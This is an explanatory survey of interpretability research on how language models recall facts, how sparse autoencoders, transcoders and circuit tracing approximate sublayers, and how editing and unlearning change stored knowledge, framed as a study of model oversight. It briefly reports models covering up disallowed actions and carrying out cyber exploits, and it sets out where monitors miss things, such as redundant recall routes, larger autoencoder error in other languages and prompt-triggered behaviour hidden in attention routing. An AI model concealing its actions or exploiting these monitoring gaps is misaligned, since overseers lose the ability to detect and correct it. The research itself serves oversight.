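*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a prompt's subject before the model can answer. It tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first froze the subject's vectors after a given layer, so that later layers could read them but not update them. On average, the model could still answer "German" if they froze the vectors after layer 4.6 in Llama or layer 8.0 in Qwen, counting from zero. They then tried skipping layers before that point, replacing the vectors in each skipped layer with those from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layer wasn't needed.

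Most facts needed several layers, but not always consecutive ones. A third of the routes in Llama and 79 percent of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to use later layers as well, it found a different route that also worked for each of 80.1 percent of the facts in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper in the model, around layer 14 on average in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen.

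It isn't clear whether the models use these alternatives when nobody interferes. Hochman and colleagues say the alternatives could be leftovers from training. They also worked with whole layers, so their results don't show how much each route depends on attention or feedforward blocks. Still, the alternatives are a problem for anyone trying to control what a model can recall by watching or disabling one site, much as backup heads are for removal.

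Even the right layer may not contain everything the model uses. When Llama had only the final version of the subject's vectors, without the earlier versions, it could no longer answer in 44.5 percent of cases. Attention evidently reads some information about the subject before the enrichment is complete.

### Trying to read the lookup itself

If feedforward blocks look up facts, it should in principle be possible to explain how their neurons do it. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is probably the most determined attempt. It focuses on the narrow task of recalling which sport an athlete plays.

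The researchers isolated a small working lookup table, without attention, using five feedforward layers from a pretrained model. They gave these layers the sum of the vectors for the tokens in an athlete's name. The layers turned this sum into a vector from which a linear readout could identify the athlete's sport, with 86 percent accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

They still could not explain how its neurons worked. They ruled out some simple hypotheses but considered the ambitious version of the project mostly a failure. One reason they give is that recalling facts is close to pure memorisation. A network that adds numbers can use a general procedure, and a researcher can look for its steps. But one athlete's sport doesn't follow from another's, so there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find. Real facts allow some rules of thumb, such as guessing someone's nationality from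 their surname, and these rules may be easier to locate.

Another difficulty is that early neurons usually respond to many unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) examines how models represent compound words such as "social security" and finds neurons that also fire on very different phrases. A model can still tell the phrases apart by using combinations of neurons. For example, 100 neurons form 4,950 possible pairs, so if each phrase activates its own pair, the model can represent far more phrases than it has neurons. But we can then learn little from any single neuron, and phrases that share a neuron interfere with each other.

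This is a setback for interpreting feedforward blocks, but it doesn't make their outputs unpredictable. A lookup table of the layers' outputs would predict them perfectly for the names on the list, as with memorised random sequences, but wouldn't explain how the layers produce them.

### A stored fact is not an unpredictable output

The oversight argument depends on which sublayer's output is hard to reproduce with a simple substitute. Causal tracing can suggest that a feedforward block stores facts, but this doesn't show that the block's output is hard to predict from its input.

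Causal tracing can't show whether a linear map could do the same job as the feedforward blocks. In the restored run, the researcher inserts an output that was saved earlier, and the result is the same whether a complicated nonlinear function or a single matrix produced it. The cutting test shows that information has to pass through the feedforward blocks, but it also can't rule out that a linear map could replace them. Nichani and colleagues proved that a linear map can store a very large number of arbitrary facts.

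Conversely, a nonlinear block can look up facts that are stored elsewhere. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies models that learn to store all of a subject's attributes, added together, in its embedding. The feedforward block learns to pick out the one needed to answer the prompt. To test this, the researchers replaced all the facts with new random ones, wrote them into the subject embeddings and left the feedforward block frozen. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without retraining.

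In such a model, the facts are in the embeddings, and the feedforward block contains a general rule for selecting attributes. A causal trace could well point to the block anyway, because the answer depends on what the block does. The experiment used artificial facts, so it doesn't establish that large language models work this way. But it shows that finding where a model recalls a fact isn't enough to determine where the fact is stored.

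The feedforward blocks involved in recall may not be especially hard to approximate, though the evidence is weak. Meng and colleagues found an early feedforward site in GPT-2 Medium too, the model in which Balogh could replace any one of the feedforward blocks in layers 2 to 15 with a linear map and barely affect perplexity. But the last tokens of subjects' names are a small part of ordinary text, so a substitute could fail on all of them without raising average perplexity much.

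Researchers could test this directly by using the linear maps only at the subject's tokens and checking whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, those blocks would be both important for recalling facts and easy to approximate. If it doesn't, the nonlinear part of their output would matter for recall, which neither the causal traces nor the average perplexity figures can establish.

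## Rebuilding sublayers from readable features

Causal tracing can show that a sublayer is necessary for a model to answer a question, but not how the sublayer produces the answer. To study that, researchers train a second network to approximate part of the model using components a person can label. The two main kinds are sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct an activation (a vector from inside the model), and transcoders, which approximate a feedforward block's output from its input.

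Autoencoders rebuild attention outputs and feedforward outputs about equally well. The two sublayers differ more in how well researchers can explain the computation behind those outputs. Transcoders can replace feedforward blocks in a running model, but the best-known method that uses them copies the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on others, from the original model.

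### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder scores an activation x against a large dictionary of learned features, sets the low scores to zero, and adds up the directions of the features that remain:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) holds the strength of each feature, σ removes low scores, and each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. A person or another language model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it.

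Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

The first term of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps the list of active features short enough to read. Building these substitutes takes a lot of compute. The whole project used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

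The penalty also determines what the autoencoder leaves out. Lieberum and colleagues scale activations so that their squared length averages 1, and one of their settings for λ is 0.001. Suppose an activation is 0.8 times direction A, plus 0.5 times direction B, plus 0.02 times direction C, where the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Including C would reduce the squared error by 0.0004 but add 0.001 to the penalty, so the reconstruction with the lowest loss omits it. At this setting, using a feature for anything that contributes less than about 3 percent of an activation's typical length increases the loss, however much later layers depend on it.

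### What the error term means for a reader

The error term is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, x − x̂. A researcher who replaces the activation with the reconstruction alone is studying a slightly different model. Adding the error back restores the original behaviour exactly but leaves part of the activation unlabelled. In both cases, the readable features may leave out an important one.

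Errors are also larger on some kinds of text. Of the text collections Lieberum and colleagues tested, the autoencoders did best on formulaic mathematics problems. They did worst on multilingual records of the European Parliament, probably because they were trained mostly on English text. This is a problem for oversight because an attacker can choose the language.

On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, autoencoders trained on the base version added almost as little loss as those trained on the chat version, but they left noticeably more variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly re-weights old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, someone who checked only the loss would miss the new features, which might well be the ones an overseer cares about.

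Even the labelled part depends somewhat on chance. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list as a known failure mode that training the same autoencoder from a different random seed can produce different features.

### The same test at three sites

*Gemma Scope* has autoencoders for the attention output, the feedforward output and the residual stream at every layer of the two smaller models. Autoencoders on the residual stream consistently increase the model's loss the most, but the share of variance left unexplained is roughly the same at all three sites. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for Gemma 3.

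Lieberum and colleagues think this is because each sublayer contributes only a small fraction of the stream. Suppose the stream typically varies from its mean by ten times as much as a sublayer's output does, and autoencoders leave 20 percent of the variance unexplained in both. The typical error is then also ten times as large in the stream, and every later layer receives it as input.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exact losses for an older model, Gemma-7B. The table compares autoencoders with similar numbers of active features, ranging from 23 to 46 overall and differing by at most eight within each layer. Each cell gives the loss in nats that the reconstruction adds. Deleting the activation entirely also adds loss, and the figure in brackets is the share of that loss the reconstruction avoids.

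| Layer | Residual stream | Feedforward output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.031 (99.8%) | 0.025 (89.1%) | 0.021 (88.7%) |
| 13 | 0.106 (99.6%) | 0.011 (76.4%) | 0.005 (63.8%) |
| 20 | 0.251 (98.5%) | 0.018 (87.8%) | 0.004 (88.2%) |
| 27 | 1.461 (85.3%) | 0.832 (96.5%) | −0.023 (104.3%) |

At layer 20, the feedforward and attention reconstructions each avoid about 88 percent of the loss that deleting the output would add. Rebuilding the feedforward output adds five times as much loss as rebuilding the attention output, but deleting it also adds about five times as much, 0.146 nats against 0.030. The gap at layer 13 is probably noise. An attention autoencoder with only 13 active features avoided 77 percent of the added loss there, more than the one in the table with 28, and deletion added only 0.014 nats.

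The high percentages for the residual stream are misleading because they are measured against deleting the stream, which is an extreme baseline. Deleting it at layer 20 raises the loss to 19.6 nats, while assigning every token the same probability would give a loss of only about 12.5 nats.

The last row is weak evidence about the sublayers. Only 5 percent of the feedforward autoencoder's features and 32 percent of the residual-stream autoencoder's were in use, so training had partly failed. The figure for attention is negative because the test text differed from Gemma's training text, and replacing the attention output with its average improved predictions on the test text.

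The sites are less comparable than they appear in the table, for two reasons. Gemma Scope's attention autoencoders rebuild the heads' outputs before the final matrix writes them to the residual stream, so their unexplained variance isn't measured on the vector that attention adds. More importantly, an autoencoder takes as input the vector it has to rebuild, so it tests whether a few features can describe an output, not whether that output can be predicted from the sublayer's input.

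In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders at the same kinds of site in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Their formula for explained variance doesn't subtract the average, and neither does Shihab and colleagues' score for attention. Gemma Scope's formula does, so its percentages can't be compared with Llama Scope's.

Some evidence still suggests that attention outputs depend more on context. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the attention autoencoder's error rises over roughly the first 100 tokens and then stays flat, while the feedforward error peaks at about the tenth token and then declines slightly. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that attention does more when there is more earlier text to use, while feedforward blocks do a lot of local processing, such as recognising short phrases.

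Attention features may also be harder to label. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), a language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then tried to use that explanation to predict where the feature would be active. The predictions were among the least accurate for features from attention outputs and for features from layer 20, one of the three layers tested.

### Transcoders

A transcoder uses the same two equations but is trained to predict the feedforward block's output from its input. Unlike an autoencoder's error, its error therefore directly measures how well a sparse, readable model can predict the block. Neither *Gemma Scope* release includes an equivalent for attention.

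With the same number of active features, transcoders in Gemma 2 2B added more loss than autoencoders on the feedforward output. This would be expected if predicting an output is harder than describing it, but earlier researchers found the opposite in GPT-2 Small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference, including Gemma's gated blocks, a training method that may help autoencoders more than transcoders, and errors in either team's code.

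The result of a comparison also depends on what is held equal. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that earlier researchers preferred transcoders partly because they changed the model's predictions less than autoencoders that left a similar share of variance unexplained. Both findings can be right, because this comparison holds reconstruction quality equal, while the other holds the number of active features equal.

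McDougall and colleagues also trained "skip" transcoders, which add a linear map from the block's input to its output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

This method combines a linear substitute with a sparse model of what the linear part misses. It gave better reconstructions for the same number of features. Because the features no longer have to represent what a matrix can compute, they should describe the nonlinear remainder, which the oversight proposal is meant to monitor.

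However, W_skip reduces readability because it is a dense matrix with no labels, and even a linear map can store many facts that an overseer might want to know.

### Circuit tracing

With a transcoder for every layer, a researcher can try to follow a computation from the prompt to the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, published in 2025 by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known method. It uses cross-layer transcoders, where each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can represent something that the model spreads over several layers.

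For one prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Run the original model and save its attention weights and the scaling factors from layer normalisation.
2. Replace the feedforward blocks with transcoder features.
3. At each layer and position, add an error node that contains whatever the features failed to reproduce.
4. Calculate how much each feature, input token and error node contributes to later features and to the answer.
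5. Remove the nodes that contribute little, leaving what they call an attribution graph.

Step 4 is simple because step 1 fixes the attention weights, which makes the direct connection between two transcoder features linear, as McDougall and colleagues explain. Suppose an early feature has strength 2 at "Needle", a head at a later position gives "Needle" a weight of 0.6, and each unit of the feature that the head copies adds 0.5 to the input of a later feature. The early feature then contributes 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the later feature's total input is 1, that is 60 percent of it.

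If an error node supplies another 30 percent, a researcher can see how much it contributed to later features but not which earlier features produced it, because error nodes have no inputs in the graph. A chain of reasoning that passes through an error node will therefore seem to start in the middle of the model.

McDougall and colleagues compared attribution graphs from cross-layer and single-layer transcoders in Gemma 3 1B, using a prompt where the model had to finish the acronym for "National Data Authority". The cross-layer graph needed fewer nodes to account for a given share of the influence on the answer, and skip connections reduced the number further. A smaller graph is easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful to the original model.

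### How often the replacement agrees with the original

With the error nodes included, the replacement always gives the original model's answer, because those nodes add back whatever the features miss. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the features are right.

The more informative test leaves out the errors and lets attention run normally on the transcoders' output. In this test on Anthropic's 18-layer research model, the most likely next token with the largest cross-layer transcoder matched the original model's on about 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. That is impressive for a model whose feedforward blocks have all been replaced with sparse, labelled features. But an overseer using the replacement to check the original would get a different next token about half the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to misbehaviour.

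*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses "reconstruction" for how closely a transcoder matches a block's output, and "replacement" for how closely the whole altered model matches the original. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good replacement, because errors build up from layer to layer, as they did with Balogh's linear maps.

Anthropic's researchers also estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

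### Why the model looked there

Fixing the attention weights makes the graph linear, but it leaves half of what attention does unexplained. When an induction head copies "sat" to the end of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the attribution graph shows that information came from "sat". It doesn't show why the head attended to "sat" and not to "mat", because that choice is part of the fixed attention weights.

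This omission is serious for the oversight proposal because routing is the part of attention that Adler and colleagues' averages predicted worst. If a model behaved badly only when a particular phrase appeared in its prompt, an attention head might well be what finds the phrase, and the graph would begin after that step.

Anthropic's researchers addressed this later in 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Their approach relies on the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors. Ferrando and colleagues combine a head's query and key matrices into a single matrix, W_QK, which gives

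score(i, j) = xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ

leaving out a constant scale. If autoencoder features describe the vector at each position, the score becomes a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. Suppose the feature "this token is *cat*" has strength 2 at the second "cat", the feature "the previous token was *cat*" has strength 1.5 at "sat", and W_QK gives this pair a value of 3. The pair then adds 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 to the score. If no other pair adds more than 1, a researcher has a readable reason for the head's choice.

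There are many more pairs of features than features, however. If each position has 100 active features, each head's score for two positions involves 10,000 feature pairs. Both positions also have reconstruction error, so some of the score comes from unlabelled parts interacting with features or with each other. And a high score doesn't guarantee a high attention weight, because the softmax compares it with the scores of all the other positions. To explain the weight properly, a researcher also has to explain why the other positions scored lower.

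Attention can also be replaced with a transcoder-like sublayer. Members of the *Llama Scope* team proposed one in 2025 called low-rank sparse attention. It has far more heads than the original sublayer, each very narrow, and only a few are active at any position. Unlike replacements that keep the original attention weights frozen, it has to learn which positions to attend to, so its errors include attending to the wrong ones. That makes it the closest match to a feedforward transcoder. Comparing the two in the same model, with the same number of active components, would give direct evidence about which sublayer is harder to approximate.

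### Is the error predictable?

Autoencoder error is partly predictable, so an overseer can't ignore it as easily as random noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear map from the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90 percent of its length. Larger autoencoders also had high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones.

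Predicting the error's length has little direct use for monitoring, because anyone running the autoencoder can get the exact error by subtraction. The errors' structure matters more. Some of what the features miss follows a simple linear rule, so a better dictionary might recover it. The rest seemed to contain fewer features that the autoencoder had yet to learn, and new autoencoders trained on it did worse. It still caused its proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions, so it can't be dismissed as noise.

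Some of an autoencoder's error may arise because it has the right features in its dictionary but fails to select them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by keeping the learned directions and choosing among them with a slower search algorithm. The search did better than the usual one-step encoder, but by a fairly small margin for the best gated autoencoders. Engels and colleagues likewise found that this kind of search only slightly reduced the error that a linear map couldn't predict, so most of that error seems to come from something other than poor selection.

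### Reading neurons directly

All of these methods assume that a model's own neurons are too tangled to read, but this has become less certain for feedforward blocks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* is subtitled "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* had already found little difference in readability between feedforward features and those of sparse autoencoders.

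In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata goes further, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence of tangled neurons and can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) reports one of Goodfire's supporting figures in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*: removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raises its loss by only 2.9 percent. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, though, that would mean about 6 percent higher perplexity.

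If Cammarata is right, feedforward blocks have an advantage over attention. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a feedforward block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own. The vectors that an attention head copies have no special coordinates, because a researcher could rotate them inside the head and undo the rotation in the output matrix without changing the head's output. Attention outputs would therefore still need a learned dictionary even if feedforward blocks didn't.

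### Anthropic's change of priorities

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely by breaking the model down into interpretable components and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and on December 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that the team no longer puts this goal first. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

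Lindsey also explains why the team can't wait. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents such as cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Even a partial answer can be useful, and newer tools such as natural language autoencoders are meant to give one by turning an activation into text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

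Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. The team still released its Gemma 3 autoencoders and transcoders, but wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research" on such tools.

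These decisions weaken the third premise of the oversight argument, that tools exist to read or change the computation that no simple substitute reproduces. Transcoders leave some of the feedforward computation in error nodes, and methods for explaining attention's routing are newer and less tested. An oversight plan that needs a full account of either sublayer would depend on research that two leading teams no longer prioritize. The decisions don't show that either sublayer is impossible to explain, since both teams were also responding to more urgent work.

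## Editing the sublayer where a computation was found

If researchers know where a model recalls a fact, they may be able to change what it recalls by editing the weights there. This would help oversight, because an overseer could correct a model or remove dangerous knowledge from it without training a new one.

Editing a model to give a new answer is fairly easy and works at almost any layer, so tracing where the model recalls the fact helps surprisingly little. Removing the old knowledge is much harder, and the choice of weights seems to matter more for that.

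### The rank-one edit

Tracing had pointed to feedforward blocks at the subject's last token, so Meng and colleagues built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to edit them. ROME changes only W, the second matrix of one block, and treats it as a linear memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the vector of hidden-unit activations just after the nonlinearity, and its value Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream.

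To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME computes a key k\* that represents "Space Needle" and a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It gets the key by averaging the activations at "Needle" over texts made of different short random openings followed by the name. It finds the value by using gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes "Paris" likely, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".

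The new matrix W + Δ has to map k\* exactly to v\* while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. If K holds those other keys as columns, the total squared change in their outputs is

‖ΔK‖² = tr(Δ C Δᵀ), where C = KKᵀ

and the constraint is Δk\* = v\* − Wk\*. Minimising this with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Putting that back into the constraint determines Λ:

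Δ = (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

Meng and colleagues state the goal as fitting all the stored pairs, which is equivalent if W already fitted them as well as possible. Nobody can list every key a model learned in training, so they estimate C from Wikipedia text.

Any other key k then moves by

Δk = s · (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

Every output that changes therefore moves along the same line, which is what "rank one" means. A key's share of the edit, s, depends on how much the key overlaps with k\*.

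### Spillover in two dimensions

Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, so W initially maps every key to itself, and an editor remaps (1, 0) to (0, 1). The output for that key must change by (−1, 1), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Old value | New value | Share of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.6 |

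The editor didn't intend to change the third key, but it receives 60 percent of the edit because it overlaps with the first. If the third key represented another Seattle landmark, the edit might also shift the model's location for that landmark towards Paris.

The matrix C can reduce this spillover for some keys but increase it for others. Suppose the sample text contains the key (0.6, 0.8) ten times for every occurrence of (−0.8, 0.6). The common key then receives only 9 percent of the edit, but (0, 1), which the first edit left unchanged, now moves to about (0.64, 0.36). The edit can therefore damage keys that are rare in the sample text, and an editor who checks only common facts would miss the damage.

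A single edit works very well on the question it targets. On 10,000 factual questions, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 22.2 percent of the time before editing and 99.8 percent after a ROME edit.

### Tracing scores and edit success

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) cast doubt on whether this success supports the tracing results. It compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. The researchers traced each fact through the feedforward layers, used ROME to edit it at nine different layers, and measured how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability each edit achieved.

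Tracing scores barely helped predict edit success, though they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised that to 94.8 percent.

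These results left little variation for tracing to explain, because ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the possible rise on average at every layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the poor result at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

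They suggest that the place where tracing finds information about the fact isn't necessarily the best place to edit. Many layers add to the residual stream at the subject's position, so a strong enough edit at one of them can override what the others contribute.

Later work mostly agrees that the layer matters and that tracing is a poor way to choose it. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tried editing each fact at every layer in three models and found that one fixed layer per model and dataset usually did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. The table gives the accuracy of the new answers on WikiBio, the dataset where the fixed layer did worst.

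| Model | Best layer for each fact | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 93.0% | 85.4% | 68.2% |

The first column is an upper bound because each layer was chosen after the results were known. Datta and colleagues also propose using gradients to estimate which layers are good to edit, without making any edits. Their approach beat tracing across several models and editing methods.

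They chose the layers only by whether the model gave the new answer to the edited question, which is a narrow test. A model edited to say the Space Needle is in Paris should also say it is in France, and the best layer to edit for the first answer may not be the best for the second.

A successful edit is also poor evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests this on attention heads that earlier research had linked to truthfulness. When a simple rule set the shifts to the heads' outputs, editing these heads gave very different results from editing random ones. With optimised shifts, 16 random heads often steered the model just as well, and editing either set worked nearly as well as retraining the whole model for truthfulness.

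### Removing the old answer

Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the edited model gave the new answer. An overseer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge also needs to know whether someone can recover the old answer.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared editing two sets of components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They chose the components with the largest traced effects on the output, which tend to extract the answer at the end of the prompt, and the feedforward layers that look up the fact earlier. For athletes and their sports, they found the lookup layers by training probes on the model's activations and looking for a sharp rise in the probes' accuracy. They made the same number of parameters trainable in each set and fine-tuned only those to replace each athlete's sport with a wrong one.

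When Guo and colleagues switched to asking for the sport in a multiple-choice format, the lookup edits produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits elsewhere. They then retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes. When tested on the other half, models edited at the traced sites recovered up to 63 percent of the old answers, but models with lookup edits recovered only about 20 percent.

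Probes suggest why editing the lookup layers worked better than editing the traced sites. After edits at the traced sites, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, so the edits had probably changed how the model output the fact more than what it had looked up. Editing random sets of feedforward layers also worked less well than editing the lookup layers, so the advantage doesn't come merely from editing feedforward blocks.

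However, the relearning result comes from a single task. On a second dataset of varied facts, retraining recovered almost nothing wherever the edit had been made, so the test couldn't distinguish the methods. But the lookup edits held up better on this dataset when the researchers paraphrased the questions, and they caused slightly fewer unintended changes to similar facts.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about unlearning methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model. Existing methods barely changed the feedforward vectors that encoded a concept and mostly suppressed them while the model ran. Directly deleting those vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

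### When the storage site is known

Researchers don't know for certain where an ordinary model stores a fact, so a failed edit could mean that they edited the wrong place or that the place doesn't matter. Two groups distinguished between these possibilities by deciding in advance which weights would learn the facts, and they reached different conclusions.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two models of seven and eight billion parameters about fictional authors, updating only a random tenth of the value vectors in the feedforward blocks. They then applied four unlearning methods either to those vectors or to a different random tenth. Targeting the vectors that had been updated made no significant difference to how well the models forgot these authors while remembering others. Five runs per condition could miss a small effect, but the average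 gap on their main score, which ranges from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.018.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people into known weights of two OLMo models. They measured precision as the probability that an unlearning method changes a random storage weight more than a random other weight. The best existing method scored 0.515, where chance is 0.5. This isn't very surprising, because the storage weights were scattered at random through nearly the whole model. A version that was given the locations of the weights to change scored 0.915, but having those locations almost guarantees a high score.

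In a more informative test, Boglioni and colleagues briefly retrained the models on other people's details and then prompted them repeatedly. The version with the known weights leaked the fewest email addresses, while the model edited with AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, leaked many. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, the best ordinary method resisted the attack as well as the one with the known weights.

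The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting by what the models could still produce, without a retraining attack, so they might have missed hidden knowledge. But they compared the same unlearning method on the right and wrong weights, while the main comparison in *LACUNA* changes both the method and the weights. Running one method on both sets of weights and then applying a retraining attack to the resulting models would show whether location matters for permanent removal.

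### Edits to attention

The rank-one formula works for any matrix that acts as a linear memory, including the output matrix of an attention sublayer. In that case, the key is the combined output of the heads just before the matrix, and the value is what the sublayer adds to the residual stream.

In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced facts in Qwen2.5-7B and found large effects for attention in roughly the first five layers. They then edited both attention and feedforward matrices, dividing the edit in proportion to each sublayer's traced effect. They report higher edit success and better generalisation than methods that edit only feedforward blocks. This suggests that attention weights are a useful place to edit, but not that they stored the original facts, since edits can succeed in weights that didn't store them. Early attention in Qwen may also just be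 combining the tokens of the subject's name.

*Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers* (2025) keeps the feedforward edits and adds learned corrections to selected attention heads. Correcting about 16 heads, a small part of attention, gave the best results on most measures.

Even an edit confined to a feedforward block takes effect partly through attention. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) examined models after several kinds of edit and found that attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and feedforward blocks together suppressed the old one. A model that has to suppress an answer may well still contain the knowledge behind it, which would fit how easily Guo and colleagues saw models relearn. Cao and colleagues also built a method that edits a model by steering the residual stream around attention, without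 changing the weights.

Attention can also spread the damage from an edit. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that some heads in an edited model attend too strongly to the edited subject, which can make the model give the new answer where it doesn't belong. An overseer who inspected only the edited block would miss this side effect. For ROME in GPT-J, restraining only those heads gave higher edit success and specificity than restraining every head. It also gave a better trade-off between the two than adjusting ROME's settings.

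### Ten thousand edits

Overseers would rarely want to change just one fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tests two methods of making 10,000 edits to GPT-J. ROME edits one fact at a time, while MEMIT, a new method, edits all the facts together. In the table, specificity is accuracy on unrelated facts that should not have changed.

| Method | Requested answer | Same question, reworded | Specificity |
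|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| ROME, one at a time | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

After 10,000 ROME edits, the model had lost almost all of the unrelated facts and most of the edits. The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The first edit moved (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). Suppose a second edit restores it. The first key, (1, 0), overlaps with the restored one, so it now maps to (0.36, 0.64) instead of (0, 1). The second edit has undone about a third of the first, because ROME's formula doesn't take earlier edits into account.

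MEMIT avoids this by solving for all the edits at once:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys, R is the difference between the values they should have and the values they have now, and C₀ represents the old keys. It also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), so no single matrix has to change as much. But it can't create room that isn't there. In two dimensions, one matrix can satisfy both edits only by moving (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25).

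The test on these 10,000 facts covered only single predictions, because the dataset has no tasks that require longer writing. The model could still have become inconsistent or repetitive over a long answer. In practice, an overseer would also make edits over months as problems came up, which is closer to the sequential case that failed than to one large batch.

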